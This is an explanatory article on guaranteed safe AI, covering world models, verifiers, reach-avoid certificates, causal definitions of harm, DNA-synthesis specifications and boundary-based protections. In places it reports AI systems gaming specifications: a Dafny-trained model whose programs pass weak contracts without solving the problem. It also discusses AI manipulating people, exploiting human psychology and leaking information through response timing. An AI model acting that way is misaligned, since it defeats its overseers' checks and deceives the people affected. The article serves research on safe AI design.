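# Formal safety specifications in guaranteed safe AI: how to specify harm

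## What a safety specification has to state

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a system may act on the world only after a mathematical check that its behaviour meets a written standard. The name and the usual definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The paper starts from the problem that testing an AI system without finding dangerous behaviour reveals little about the inputs that were not tried. For example, ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

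A guarantee in guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world, including the uncertainty about those changes. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and with what probability. The verifier is a procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the verifier can do this, nobody has to understand the neural network itself.

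The world model is there because safety mostly concerns outcomes. Some useful properties involve only a system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a tiny change to a picture must not change the label a classifier gives it. Physical safety is different, as Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, pointed out: a rule that nobody gets hurt has no meaning until someone has described the surroundings in which people could get hurt. (David Dalrymple also writes under the name davidad.)

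The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. A program that provably meets a correct specification can still act unsafely if its sensors report the wrong state or its actions have effects that the model lacks, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes of AI in physical settings. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. It says investigators have traced them all to requirements validation, the step at which engineers check that the safety requirements cover the hazards. In the 737 MCAS crashes, the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that guaranteed safe AI covers three of the eight steps of ordinary safety engineering and leaves out the most failure-prone ones, such as hazard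 analysis. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because aircraft makers know how to verify their software, while nobody yet knows how to verify large neural networks. The aviation record is still a reason to expect problems in the specification even after verification succeeds.

### The formal definition

In the paper's appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts as functions. A policy π is the system's rule of conduct: it takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. It returns a set because some uncertainty, such as how a particular person will react, does not come with known odds. The specification ψ is then a function

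ψ : Π × M → [0, 1],

where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in some permissible set.

The definition leaves open what the number measures. It could be a probability of disaster, a bounded score, or 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "not". Whoever writes a specification has to define both what the number means and which values are permissible. Choosing the permissible set means judging how much risk people should accept, which the paper would leave to collective deliberation.

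Suppose a controller sets the charging current of a large battery 10,000 times in 24 hours. The world model describes how current, outside air and the age of the cells affect the cells' temperature. Let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability, across all the distributions the model allows, that some cell overheats within the 24 hours, and let the permissible set run from 0 to 0.001. The verifier cannot find the exact value of ψ(π, m), but it proves that the value is at most 0.0008, so the controller passes. If the best bound it could prove were 0.0012, the controller would fail, even if the true value were far lower.

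Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule in a footnote for applying a proof about a modelled battery to a real one. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a million per step and 10,000 steps, the lower bound is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.0%. With an error chance of one in ten thousand, it is only about 37%.

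Even if the model has a 99.0% chance of not failing, the total chance of overheating could be as high as about 0.011, roughly eleven times the limit. That is the worst case, in which the battery overheats whenever the model fails, and almost all of the risk comes from model error. To keep the total under 0.001 in that case, the modellers would have to push the error below about two in a hundred million per step. The actual risk will usually be lower, since most modelling errors do not cause overheating, but a bound of 0.0008 on its own can give a false impression of where the risk comes from.

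### Ways of writing it down

The battery's requirement combines time and chance, so the specification language must express both. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) lists four: next, always, eventually and until. A formula in this logic is true or false of a whole history of events. For example, "always below 60 degrees" is true of a day if the cells never reach 60 degrees, while a discharge before the operator confirms makes "no discharge until the operator confirms" false. Probabilistic versions add a probability threshold, so a formula can require the cells to stay below 60 degrees for 24 hours with probability at least 0.999.

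Other requirements need a counterfactual query, a question about how events would have gone if one thing had been different. Dalrymple's example is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Without the comparison to doing nothing, the controller would be held responsible for every accident near it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 successor to Dalrymple's document, keeps both temporal formulas and queries against a do-nothing baseline.

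The most common pattern in control engineering is the reach-avoid specification, which requires a system to reach certain states while staying out of others. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, define it by its target states, unsafe states, initial states and a probability threshold ρ. From every initial state, the system must have a probability of at least ρ of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one. In their example, a robot on a slippery warehouse floor has to get from one room to the next without hitting a wall, with ρ = 0.88.

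The proof is a certificate, a function that assigns each state a nonnegative number. The number must be at most 1 wherever the robot may start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the walls, which is about 8.3 for ρ = 0.88. Elsewhere it must fall on average with every step until the robot reaches the target. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average has at most a 12% chance of ever reaching 8.3, so the robot avoids the walls with probability at least 0.88. The guarantee depends on the floor plan. When an obstacle turned up in another room and Lutz and colleagues declared that whole room unsafe, the same certificate supported a threshold of only 0.70.

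Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) observe in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* that reach-avoid requirements also serve as building blocks for more complicated objectives. Their method can search for a controller and its certificate together. The "reach" half matters because a battery controller that never charges anything would still meet the overheating limit.

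### How it differs from a reward function

Much of the AI safety literature describes desired behaviour with a reward function. In the standard, Markovian form, the function gives each step a number that depends only on that step, and the policy is trained to maximise the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. They found that Markovian rewards could not express most of these tasks. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and proved that linear temporal logic and reward machines, which are rewards with a memory, can each express tasks that the other cannot. They found no formalism that was both highly expressive and easy to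 optimise.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow bounded reward functions as a special case of a specification but exclude unbounded ones, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely. They argue that an unbounded reward can always be increased, so optimising for it leads towards ever stranger policies. By contrast, once a controller has met a risk limit of 0.001, reducing the risk further doesn't improve its score.

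The permissible set achieves this by fixing a point at which the score is good enough. A bounded score alone would not, since it can keep rising towards 1 forever. The permissible set only partly solves the problem, because the battery's owner still wants fast charging, so training will favour the fastest-charging policy that passes the check. That policy may well sit right at the edge of what the specification permits, and training will reward exploiting any gap in the specification that allows faster charging.

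### How much to specify

The author of a specification must also decide how much of what people care about to put into it. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: a text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets.
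- Level 3: hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
- Level 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the link between human concepts and physical states.
- Level 5: a specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which humans have audited.
- Level 6: hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties, at the price of much effort.
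- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts.

Engineers routinely work at level 3, when they prove that a drone will stay in a safe region or that a medical device's software has some property. The paper suggests early successes of similar scale, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. At level 4, a formula might contain the predicate "injured" and rely on a trained network to classify which arrangements of matter count as an injured person. This makes the specification much shorter, but the difficult part, defining injury, is then contained in a network that nobody can read.

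The ranking assumes that each specification succeeds. A faulty attempt at level 7 could be far worse than a sound specification at level 3, so aiming for the highest level is not always best. The choice is hard for general-purpose systems, because level 3 is too narrow for them and level 7 looks out of reach. Is there a stable level in between, at which a specification rules out harm without first encoding everything people value?

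### The gap between what is written and what is meant

Level 7 would require fully solving the value specification problem, which is the difficulty of writing down what people want so that the written version matches what they mean. The problem is smaller at lower levels, but it remains. For example, a specification that forbids a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice has to define harm, and whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it.

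The usual workaround is a proxy, something that is easier to define and measure than harm and normally accompanies it. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose the battery's specification refers to a temperature sensor on the casing. With an ordinary controller, the sensor is a fair guide to the temperature of the cells. But an optimiser searching for the fastest charge tries a vast number of current patterns, and some may heat the core in bursts too short for the casing sensor to register. The optimiser selects those patterns because they charge quickly and meet the specification. A strong optimiser is good at finding conditions in which the proxy fails to track the harm, even if they are rare.

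*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, gives examples of programs that passed formal verification without solving the intended problem. Tan trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal contract, and rewarded it for programs that passed. The average score on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. In one case, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned zero. In another, the contract contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the program called it. The training setup rejected any program that altered its contract or switched off verification, so these programs did satisfy their specifications. Tan inspected the outputs for only five problems, so it is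 unclear how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. In a new run on problems filtered for faithful and non-trivial contracts, the score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097, though the new problems were also harder in other ways.

AI systems may become better at writing specifications, which would help. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could turn 581 programming-contest problems into formal specifications, using official test cases and inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and the other leading models got between 51.1% and 57.8%. Newer models have presumably improved on that. Some specifications were too weak, which would let the verifier certify a wrong program, and others were too strong, which would make it reject a correct one. A second language model,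 acting as judge, missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found the same weakness in formal checks on AI agents' plans. The machine translations into logic were usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so a proof based on them risks giving false assurance.

For safety, a specification that permits harmful actions is worse than one that forbids harmless ones. One strategy is therefore to write a conservative specification, which forbids some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. Meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, as one candidate, a requirement that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world at all. Conservative specifications make a system less useful, and a system that may not influence anything has little use. It is also hard to tell whether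 a specification of harm is too strong or too weak. Agarwal and colleagues could tell for their specifications because each contest problem came with inputs and outputs whose correctness nobody disputed. There is no similar reference for harm, since people disagree about whether a given person in a given case was harmed at all.

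## Defining harm in general or for one domain

A causal definition of harm separates the question of what caused an outcome from the question of how well off the person should have been. People who disagree about whether an action harmed someone may disagree about either question. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition in an appendix and call it "an appealing starting point". It is a short version of the full definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022).

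### The causal definition

A causal model is a set of variables, with equations that give the value of each from the values of its causes. To find out what a different action would have led to, the modeller fixes the action at its new value and recalculates everything downstream. Beckers and colleagues add a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible outcome, usually the affected person's own, and a default utility d, the reference level below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

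1. The actual outcome has a utility below d.
2. There is an alternative action such that taking the actual one instead caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling system gives a patient a late appointment, and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.4. An earlier free slot would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.6, both conditions hold and the system harmed the patient. If the default is 0.3, the first condition fails and the system merely failed to make the patient better off, even though the appointment, the free slot and the patient's health are the same.

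The second condition covers cases where nobody could have brought the person up to the default. If the only other slot would have led to 0.3, the system did no harm, even with a default of 0.6. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a disease that surgery can relieve only temporarily. A successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health, but it would be odd to call it harmful.

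Dalrymple and colleagues count an action as the cause of an outcome if the alternative action would have led to a different outcome. Beckers and colleagues describe a case in which this simple test fails. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died even if the drone had held fire, so by the simple test the bombing did them no harm. The fuller definition lets the modeller hold other variables at their actual values during the comparison. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, and with that held fixed, the refugees live if the drone holds fire, so the bombing counts as harm. A safety specification that uses the simple test therefore allows damage that something else was about to do.

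The verdict can also depend on which actions the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The manufacturer's model has two actions, steering into the fence and doing nothing. With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse for him. Bob says the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third action, and he would indeed have steered clear, the car strictly harmed him.

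### What the definition takes as given

The utilities and the default are value judgements that cannot be derived from the causal model. Beckers and colleagues say that anyone who claims harm has to justify both. They compare a diner who leaves no tip in the United States with one who leaves no tip in a European country where waiters don't expect it. The causal structure is the same and the utilities can be too, but the American waiter's default includes the tip, so only the diner in the United States does harm. They also treat disputes over euthanasia as disagreements about the right default for a patient in great pain. Whose utility to use is also open to debate. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, they suggest that the parent's view of the child's good may be the better one to use. They offer no general recipe for choosing a default and regard this flexibility as an advantage.

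It helps in analysing disputes, but a verifier needs the number before the system acts. The verifier also needs utilities for every outcome in the world model and for every person the system might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that doing this in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally intractable in general, though Beckers and colleagues expect this to be manageable because their models will have few variables. That is reasonable for one car accident, but less so for a general-purpose AI system.

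Still, this definition requires less than a full account of human values. Whoever writes the specification has to rank outcomes that are worse than the default, but not those that are better, since none of those can be a harm. For example, they don't have to rank two good lives that a patient might choose between if both are better than the default.

### Comparing with doing nothing

The do-nothing baseline in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* removes the need for a default utility, because the world model can work out where inaction leads.

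A baseline of inaction can misjudge failures to help. If a hospital monitoring system detects that a patient's heart is stopping and does not sound the alarm, its conduct matches the baseline, so the harm is zero whatever the utilities are. The causal definition counts this as harm if the default is that hospital patients get help. Most people would agree, because the system's purpose is to sound the alarm. For a delivery robot that happened to be in the corridor, zero harm seems more reasonable. The right baseline therefore depends on the system's job, which someone has to decide.

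A do-nothing baseline is also too lenient where inaction would be disastrous. Bob's car passes the test by driving into the fence because doing nothing would have hurt him more, even if braking could have left him unhurt. If switching off a power grid's controller would cause a blackout, the controller passes as long as it does less damage than the blackout would. The baseline works best where conditions would stay acceptable without the system.

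### A rival definition

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also compare actions, but they let the modeller choose the default action. It might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the clinical guidelines. The harm of an action is then the expected loss of utility compared with the default, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))].

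The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a system that compares only outcomes cannot choose between them. If a life saved counts as 1 and harm is measured against a default of no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

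A specification can set a limit on this number, but outcome statistics alone do not determine it. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the patients whom treatment 2 kills are a random selection. If they were all people who would have died anyway, the harm would be 0, and if they were all people who would have recovered, it would be 0.2. A clinical trial would give the same results in each case. So a world model that gives only the probability of each next state, as in the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, is not enough to calculate harm unless its states include whatever determines how a patient will respond. Richens and colleagues note that harm can be given an upper bound when the causal model is unknown, and a verifier needs such a bound. Here, though, the bound from recovery rates alone is 0.2 for both treatments, so it does not distinguish between them.

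Beckers and colleagues object that under this definition an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, though the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues discuss almost the same case and answer that the question is about the treatment itself, so the default should be no treatment. That gives the right result, but only because a person has read the question and picked a suitable default.

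Richens and colleagues object in turn that the causal definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to his drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. But the causal definition lets the modeller hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have worked, so under this definition the officer harmed the soldier.

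For a safety specification, a false alarm is usually less serious than a missed harm, but the causal definition could make false alarms very common. If an AI dispatcher has one ambulance and two dying callers, and the default for each caller is to live, the dispatcher harms somebody wherever it sends the ambulance. A specification that forbade all harm would then be impossible to satisfy, and one that allowed some harm would need a rule for adding up harms to different people. Beckers and colleagues doubt that a sum weighted by probability is always right. If the baseline is instead doing nothing, the dispatcher harms nobody by sending the ambulance to either caller, but it also harms nobody by not sending the ambulance at all.

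Neither definition seems clearly better for every purpose. Both let whoever applies them choose the default, so a general specification of harm still contains part of the value specification problem, in a smaller and more visible form.

### Three specifications for DNA synthesis

The alternative to defining harm in general is to find a checkable property that rules out one particular danger. DNA synthesis machines, which make genetic material to order, are the most debated case because someone could use them to make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues give the broad example that a system should reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and accept those that are good for human health.

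In a critique of guaranteed safe AI published in August 2024, Andrew Dickson took the demand to specify harm literally. According to Ammann's summary in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. He concluded that "we should not expect provably-safe DNA synthesis machines". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, estimated that they were "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" away. Even with such a simulation, people would still have to decide which changes to a body count as harm and how much risk is acceptable.

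Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he had never proposed having a machine work out which sequences are safe. He assumes a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a body such as a biosafety board. The specification is that the machine makes only sequences on the list. Checking a sequence against the list is easy, and the hard engineering is ensuring that neither people nor a powerful AI can bypass the check. The board handles all the biology and value judgements. If it lists a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid. A researcher with a new, harmless sequence has to wait for approval.

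Ammann proposes an intermediate specification that checks whether any protein the sequence codes for could help a virus enter human cells. A virus must enter human cells to infect anyone, so if none could, the sequence cannot produce an infectious virus. This check doesn't require simulating a human body. It is a conservative specification in the sense of the previous section and, as Ammann acknowledges, would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. People would still have to decide which of these are worth an exception. The check needs much less biology than Dickson's version, though still more than anyone can do reliably today. It covers only infection, whereas the example of Dalrymple and colleagues also includes toxic chemicals.

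### Can anyone specify a non-trivial safety property?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model and a safety specification don't solve the problem. In his talk, he argued that they have "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. In a comment under Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

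Ammann argues that a specification can be much narrower than a theory of harm. It can set conservative limits on the states a particular system may enter and leave performance to a separate requirement, as in a reach-avoid problem.

A backup controller makes the task easier still. In the design Ammann describes, an advanced AI controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that for the next two steps or so the system will stay in a state from which the backup can bring it back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe for all time. For a large battery, that could mean a temperature from which the backup can still cool the cells in time. If the next steps might take the system out of those states, the backup takes over. Engineers still have to define the safe states and trust the backup, and the method only suits dangers that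 the backup can reverse, unlike a chatbot persuading someone to hand over their savings.

Ammann also points out that people can read and dispute an explicit specification, whereas it is hard to tell how training a language model on a list of written principles will affect its behaviour. Being able to inspect a specification makes mistakes easier to find, including with AI tools that look for gaps, but it does not show that a good specification exists.

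Hatfield-Dodds also objected that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee holds relative to a world model, and monitoring is how operators find out that the model is wrong. His stronger objection is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann accepts much of the case for restricting the approach to closed domains, and recommends guaranteed safe AI for electrical grids and supply chains but considers chatbots a poor fit because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety.

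Software is the domain where the sceptics now look too pessimistic. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. These properties are useful and hard to call trivial. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof. By comparison, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

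One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The rules of the programming language and the chip define a memory error, so nobody has to choose a utility or a default. A program without memory errors can still send a fraudulent invoice or give a patient the wrong dose. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly supported using AI to write verified software, but that it was no substitute for work on AI safety. The new proofs are compatible with that view.

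### The challenge about human psychology

According to Ammann, guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how to specify that an AI does not do this, or how to build a cautious but valid model of human psychology to check it against. The commenter also asked what share of valuable work such systems could do if they were used only for tasks with formally checkable solutions. Ammann did not reply in the thread.

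Another commenter tried to build an answer from the post, in which Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The commenter proposed assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can manipulate people, and limiting the AI's total output to fewer than N bits. This replaces "exploits human psychology" with something a machine can count, much as Ammann's DNA test replaces "harms a human body".

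But nobody knows a safe value for the bit limit N. The commenter noted that it would depend on how quickly the bits arrive, and that an AI could leak extra information through how long it takes to answer. A paragraph of ordinary English carries hundreds of bits, so a strict limit would rule out conversation. It would also restrict a fire warning and a blackmail message of the same length equally. Telling them apart requires an account of how a message affects its reader. The work on boundaries, a third approach besides general definitions and narrow substitutes, tries to provide one.

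## Protecting people's boundaries instead of listing harms

A specification based on boundaries forbids an AI system from affecting the inside of a person's body or mind except through the channels that normally connect that person to the world. If it worked, nobody would have to assign a utility to every outcome or write a separate property for every danger. The idea comes from «Boundaries», a 2022 series of posts by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, saw it as a general prohibition that covers much less than human values do.

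### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

In December 2022, davidad outlined an early version of guaranteed safe AI in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Stakeholders would state their wishes in the terms of the world model. The plan aimed to end the period of acute danger from AI and leave fuller alignment with human values for later. He has since said that *Safeguarded AI* made the draft largely outdated.

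One of the plan's assumptions is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). It supposes a set of features of the modelled future that people can understand, each scoring 0 when nothing is wrong and less than 0 otherwise. The hypothesis makes two claims about them:

- Sufficiency: if all the features stay near 0, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe.
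- Feasibility: technology within reach of current science can very probably keep them at 0.

The property davidad hoped to find, which he called Q, had to meet two conditions. Everything humanity would endorse on full reflection should imply Q, and Q should imply that the AI does not kill everyone. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A rule that the AI must change nothing would stop it from killing everyone, but no useful system could keep that rule. A rule against launching nuclear weapons is easy to keep, but it leaves other routes to extinction open. davidad was optimistic about finding Q largely because of the work on boundaries by Critch and Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the theory of agents.

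Feasibility also depends on whose conduct counts. If the features cover all boundary violations in the world, a score of 0 requires the AI to police human criminals too. According to a footnote in davidad's post, only the difference made by the AI's own actions would count during an initial period.

### Critch's definition

The definition builds on the Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, so that once the state of the blanket is known, observing the outside adds no information about the inside. Suppose a fire heats a room and a thermometer measures the air beside it. The temperature of that air acts as the blanket, because anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the thermometer's reading by looking at the fire.

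Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each time t into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the living system, such as a person's organs and thoughts.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the features that the inside mainly controls, such as speech and movement.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as what the eyes and ears register.
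- E, the environment, is everything else.

Ideally, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Since no real system is sealed this well, Critch measures the leaks. Infiltration at one time step is

I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

Here I stands for conditional mutual information. It is the number of bits that the environment's state adds to a prediction of the next inside and active states, for someone who already knows the present inside, active and passive states. Exfiltration is the mirror image,

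I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ),

the information about the inside that gets out without passing through the person's actions, as it would if a machine could read minds. Critch then combines the steps by taking, for example, the average or the maximum over time.

The definition also requires the inside and the boundary to carry out together a decision process that keeps the whole arrangement going. Critch represents this process by a decision rule, which predicts the next inside and active states from V, A and P alone. The rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. In this sense, the system survives for as long as the rule continues to describe it well.

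None of this refers to anyone's preferences. In a later post, *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences because different observers can measure the same flow of information, while preferences show only indirectly in behaviour. He also suspects that very different living systems would converge on respect for boundaries as a norm, though he calls this speculation.

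### A one-bit example

Suppose the inside of a system is a single bit and the environment is another bit, set by a fair coin. Suppose also that the present V, A and P carry no information about the environment's bit. The calculation leaves out the next active state.

If the environment acts only through the senses, its bit reaches P first and the inside one step later. At each step, P already contains whatever is about to affect the inside, so the environment adds nothing to the prediction and infiltration is 0.

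Now suppose the environment's bit sets the next inner state half the time, at random, and a separate fair coin sets it the rest of the time. The inner state then matches the environment's bit with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A predictor that doesn't know the environment's bit has one bit of uncertainty about the next inner state. Learning the environment's bit reduces that uncertainty to about 0.81 bits, the same as for a coin that lands one way three times in four. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.19 bits.

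The number of bits that cross a person's boundary does not measure how bad the interference is. A decision to kill or spare someone carries at most one bit, while the vibrations of a passing lorry may carry many more into a person's body. A limit on infiltration strict enough to prevent murder would therefore forbid much harmless contact. Critch's condition about decisions helps because a dead person no longer follows the decision rule, whereas someone standing near a lorry still does.

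### Lies and manipulation

A lie that arrives through the eyes or ears has an infiltration score of 0. Its words are already part of P, so knowing that they are false doesn't help someone who knows the full state of P and V predict the victim's next thoughts. A fire warning and a blackmail message get the same score, so infiltration can't be used to distinguish them, and neither could a limit on message length. The researcher Chris Lakin (also known as Chipmonk) explains Critch's construction in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), where a commenter objected that it doesn't help much to know an attacker can only come through the expected channel.

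Critch's informal idea of a violation is broader than his formula and would clearly cover some lies. In Part 3b, he writes that an AI crosses a boundary if it interferes with people's perceptions in a way that makes them less able to decide whether to correct it.

davidad proposed a different test in January 2024, in a reply under Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*. Take a simplified model of a person in which the world acts only through the usual channels. An action pierces the boundary if it causes that model to predict worse, compared with a model that has the same variables but allows influences to cross the boundary. A commenter had asked about seven cases, and davidad judged them as follows:

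| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not |
| Encasing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably |
| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an advert they just saw | Definitely not |
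| Showing them the advert as well | Maybe |

The concrete counts because people can normally walk from one street to the next, and a model that assumes this would now make wrong predictions. More concrete around someone who is already imprisoned would not count, since it causes no further error. The advert is a problem for the same reason. Because the test is based on what is normal, it would catch unprecedented forms of persuasion but permit familiar ones, and davidad remarked that existing advertising is "already pretty bad".

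davidad called this a weak point and suggested two additions. The first is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AI supervisors of roughly human ability would reject any action that amounts to a message. This could suit a system that controls an electrical grid, but it rules out an assistant or a tutor. The second is a separate criterion for deception, which requires a model of what people believe. He conceded that treating mental states as beliefs about the world is not entirely accurate, and he asked for more proposals.

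### Consent

People also sometimes want others to cross their boundaries. In Part 3a, Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open up to each other to exchange DNA. He does not count this as a violation if each organism's decision rule keeps working and itself leads the organism to open. On this view, crossing someone's boundary is acceptable when it accords with that person's decision rule.

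In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue with Lakin from February 2024, davidad described a human case in which a patient consents to surgery to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, and neither patient nor surgeon could prevent it from doing so. Avoiding this requires a "boundary protocol", a formal rule for how one party may open a boundary to another. davidad thought Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

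Consent is limited in scope, which is part of the difficulty. Critch gives the example of a homeowner who asks an electrician in to do repairs. The homeowner has agreed to changes in the wiring, but not to a thermostat that sends emails from the homeowner's account, even though a thermostat is electrical equipment. A protocol therefore has to record both whether someone gave permission and what it was for.

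An exemption for consent also brings back the problem of manipulation. Suppose an AI lies to a healthy person until they ask for an operation. The lie has an infiltration of 0, and the person's request then exempts the operation. Until a specification distinguishes manipulation from honest advice, the exemption gives the AI a reason to manipulate people into consenting.

### Objections to the mathematics

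Sam Eisenstat objected that a standard Markov blanket can't follow an agent that moves, an argument Abram Demski published in November 2023 as *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*. A standard Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes in a causal diagram, and in a diagram of basic physics each node belongs to a particular place and time. A grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, so no set of nodes chosen in advance will contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else. The modeller could instead give the grasshopper its own node wherever it goes, but would have to identify the grasshopper first.

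John Wentworth replied that this interpretation of Markov blankets is too narrow. The blanket can consist of quantities such as "the temperature at the surface of the skin", which are well defined wherever the skin happens to be. Demski accepted the point and marked the argument as resting on an unnecessary assumption, but added that quantities defined this way might not fit into a causal diagram, and Critch needs causal directions to tell perception from action. Wentworth agreed that the simplest setup lacks an account of where the agent is.

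This matters less for a safety specification than for a theory of agents. davidad told Lakin that he mainly expected people to help build the world model's list of objects, so the model could contain a variable for each person from the start. This approach loses some of the objectivity that made boundaries attractive. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, make a related criticism of theories in biology and philosophy of mind. They argue that Markov blankets are a tool for drawing inferences within a model, and that writers have mistaken them for the physical edges of organisms.

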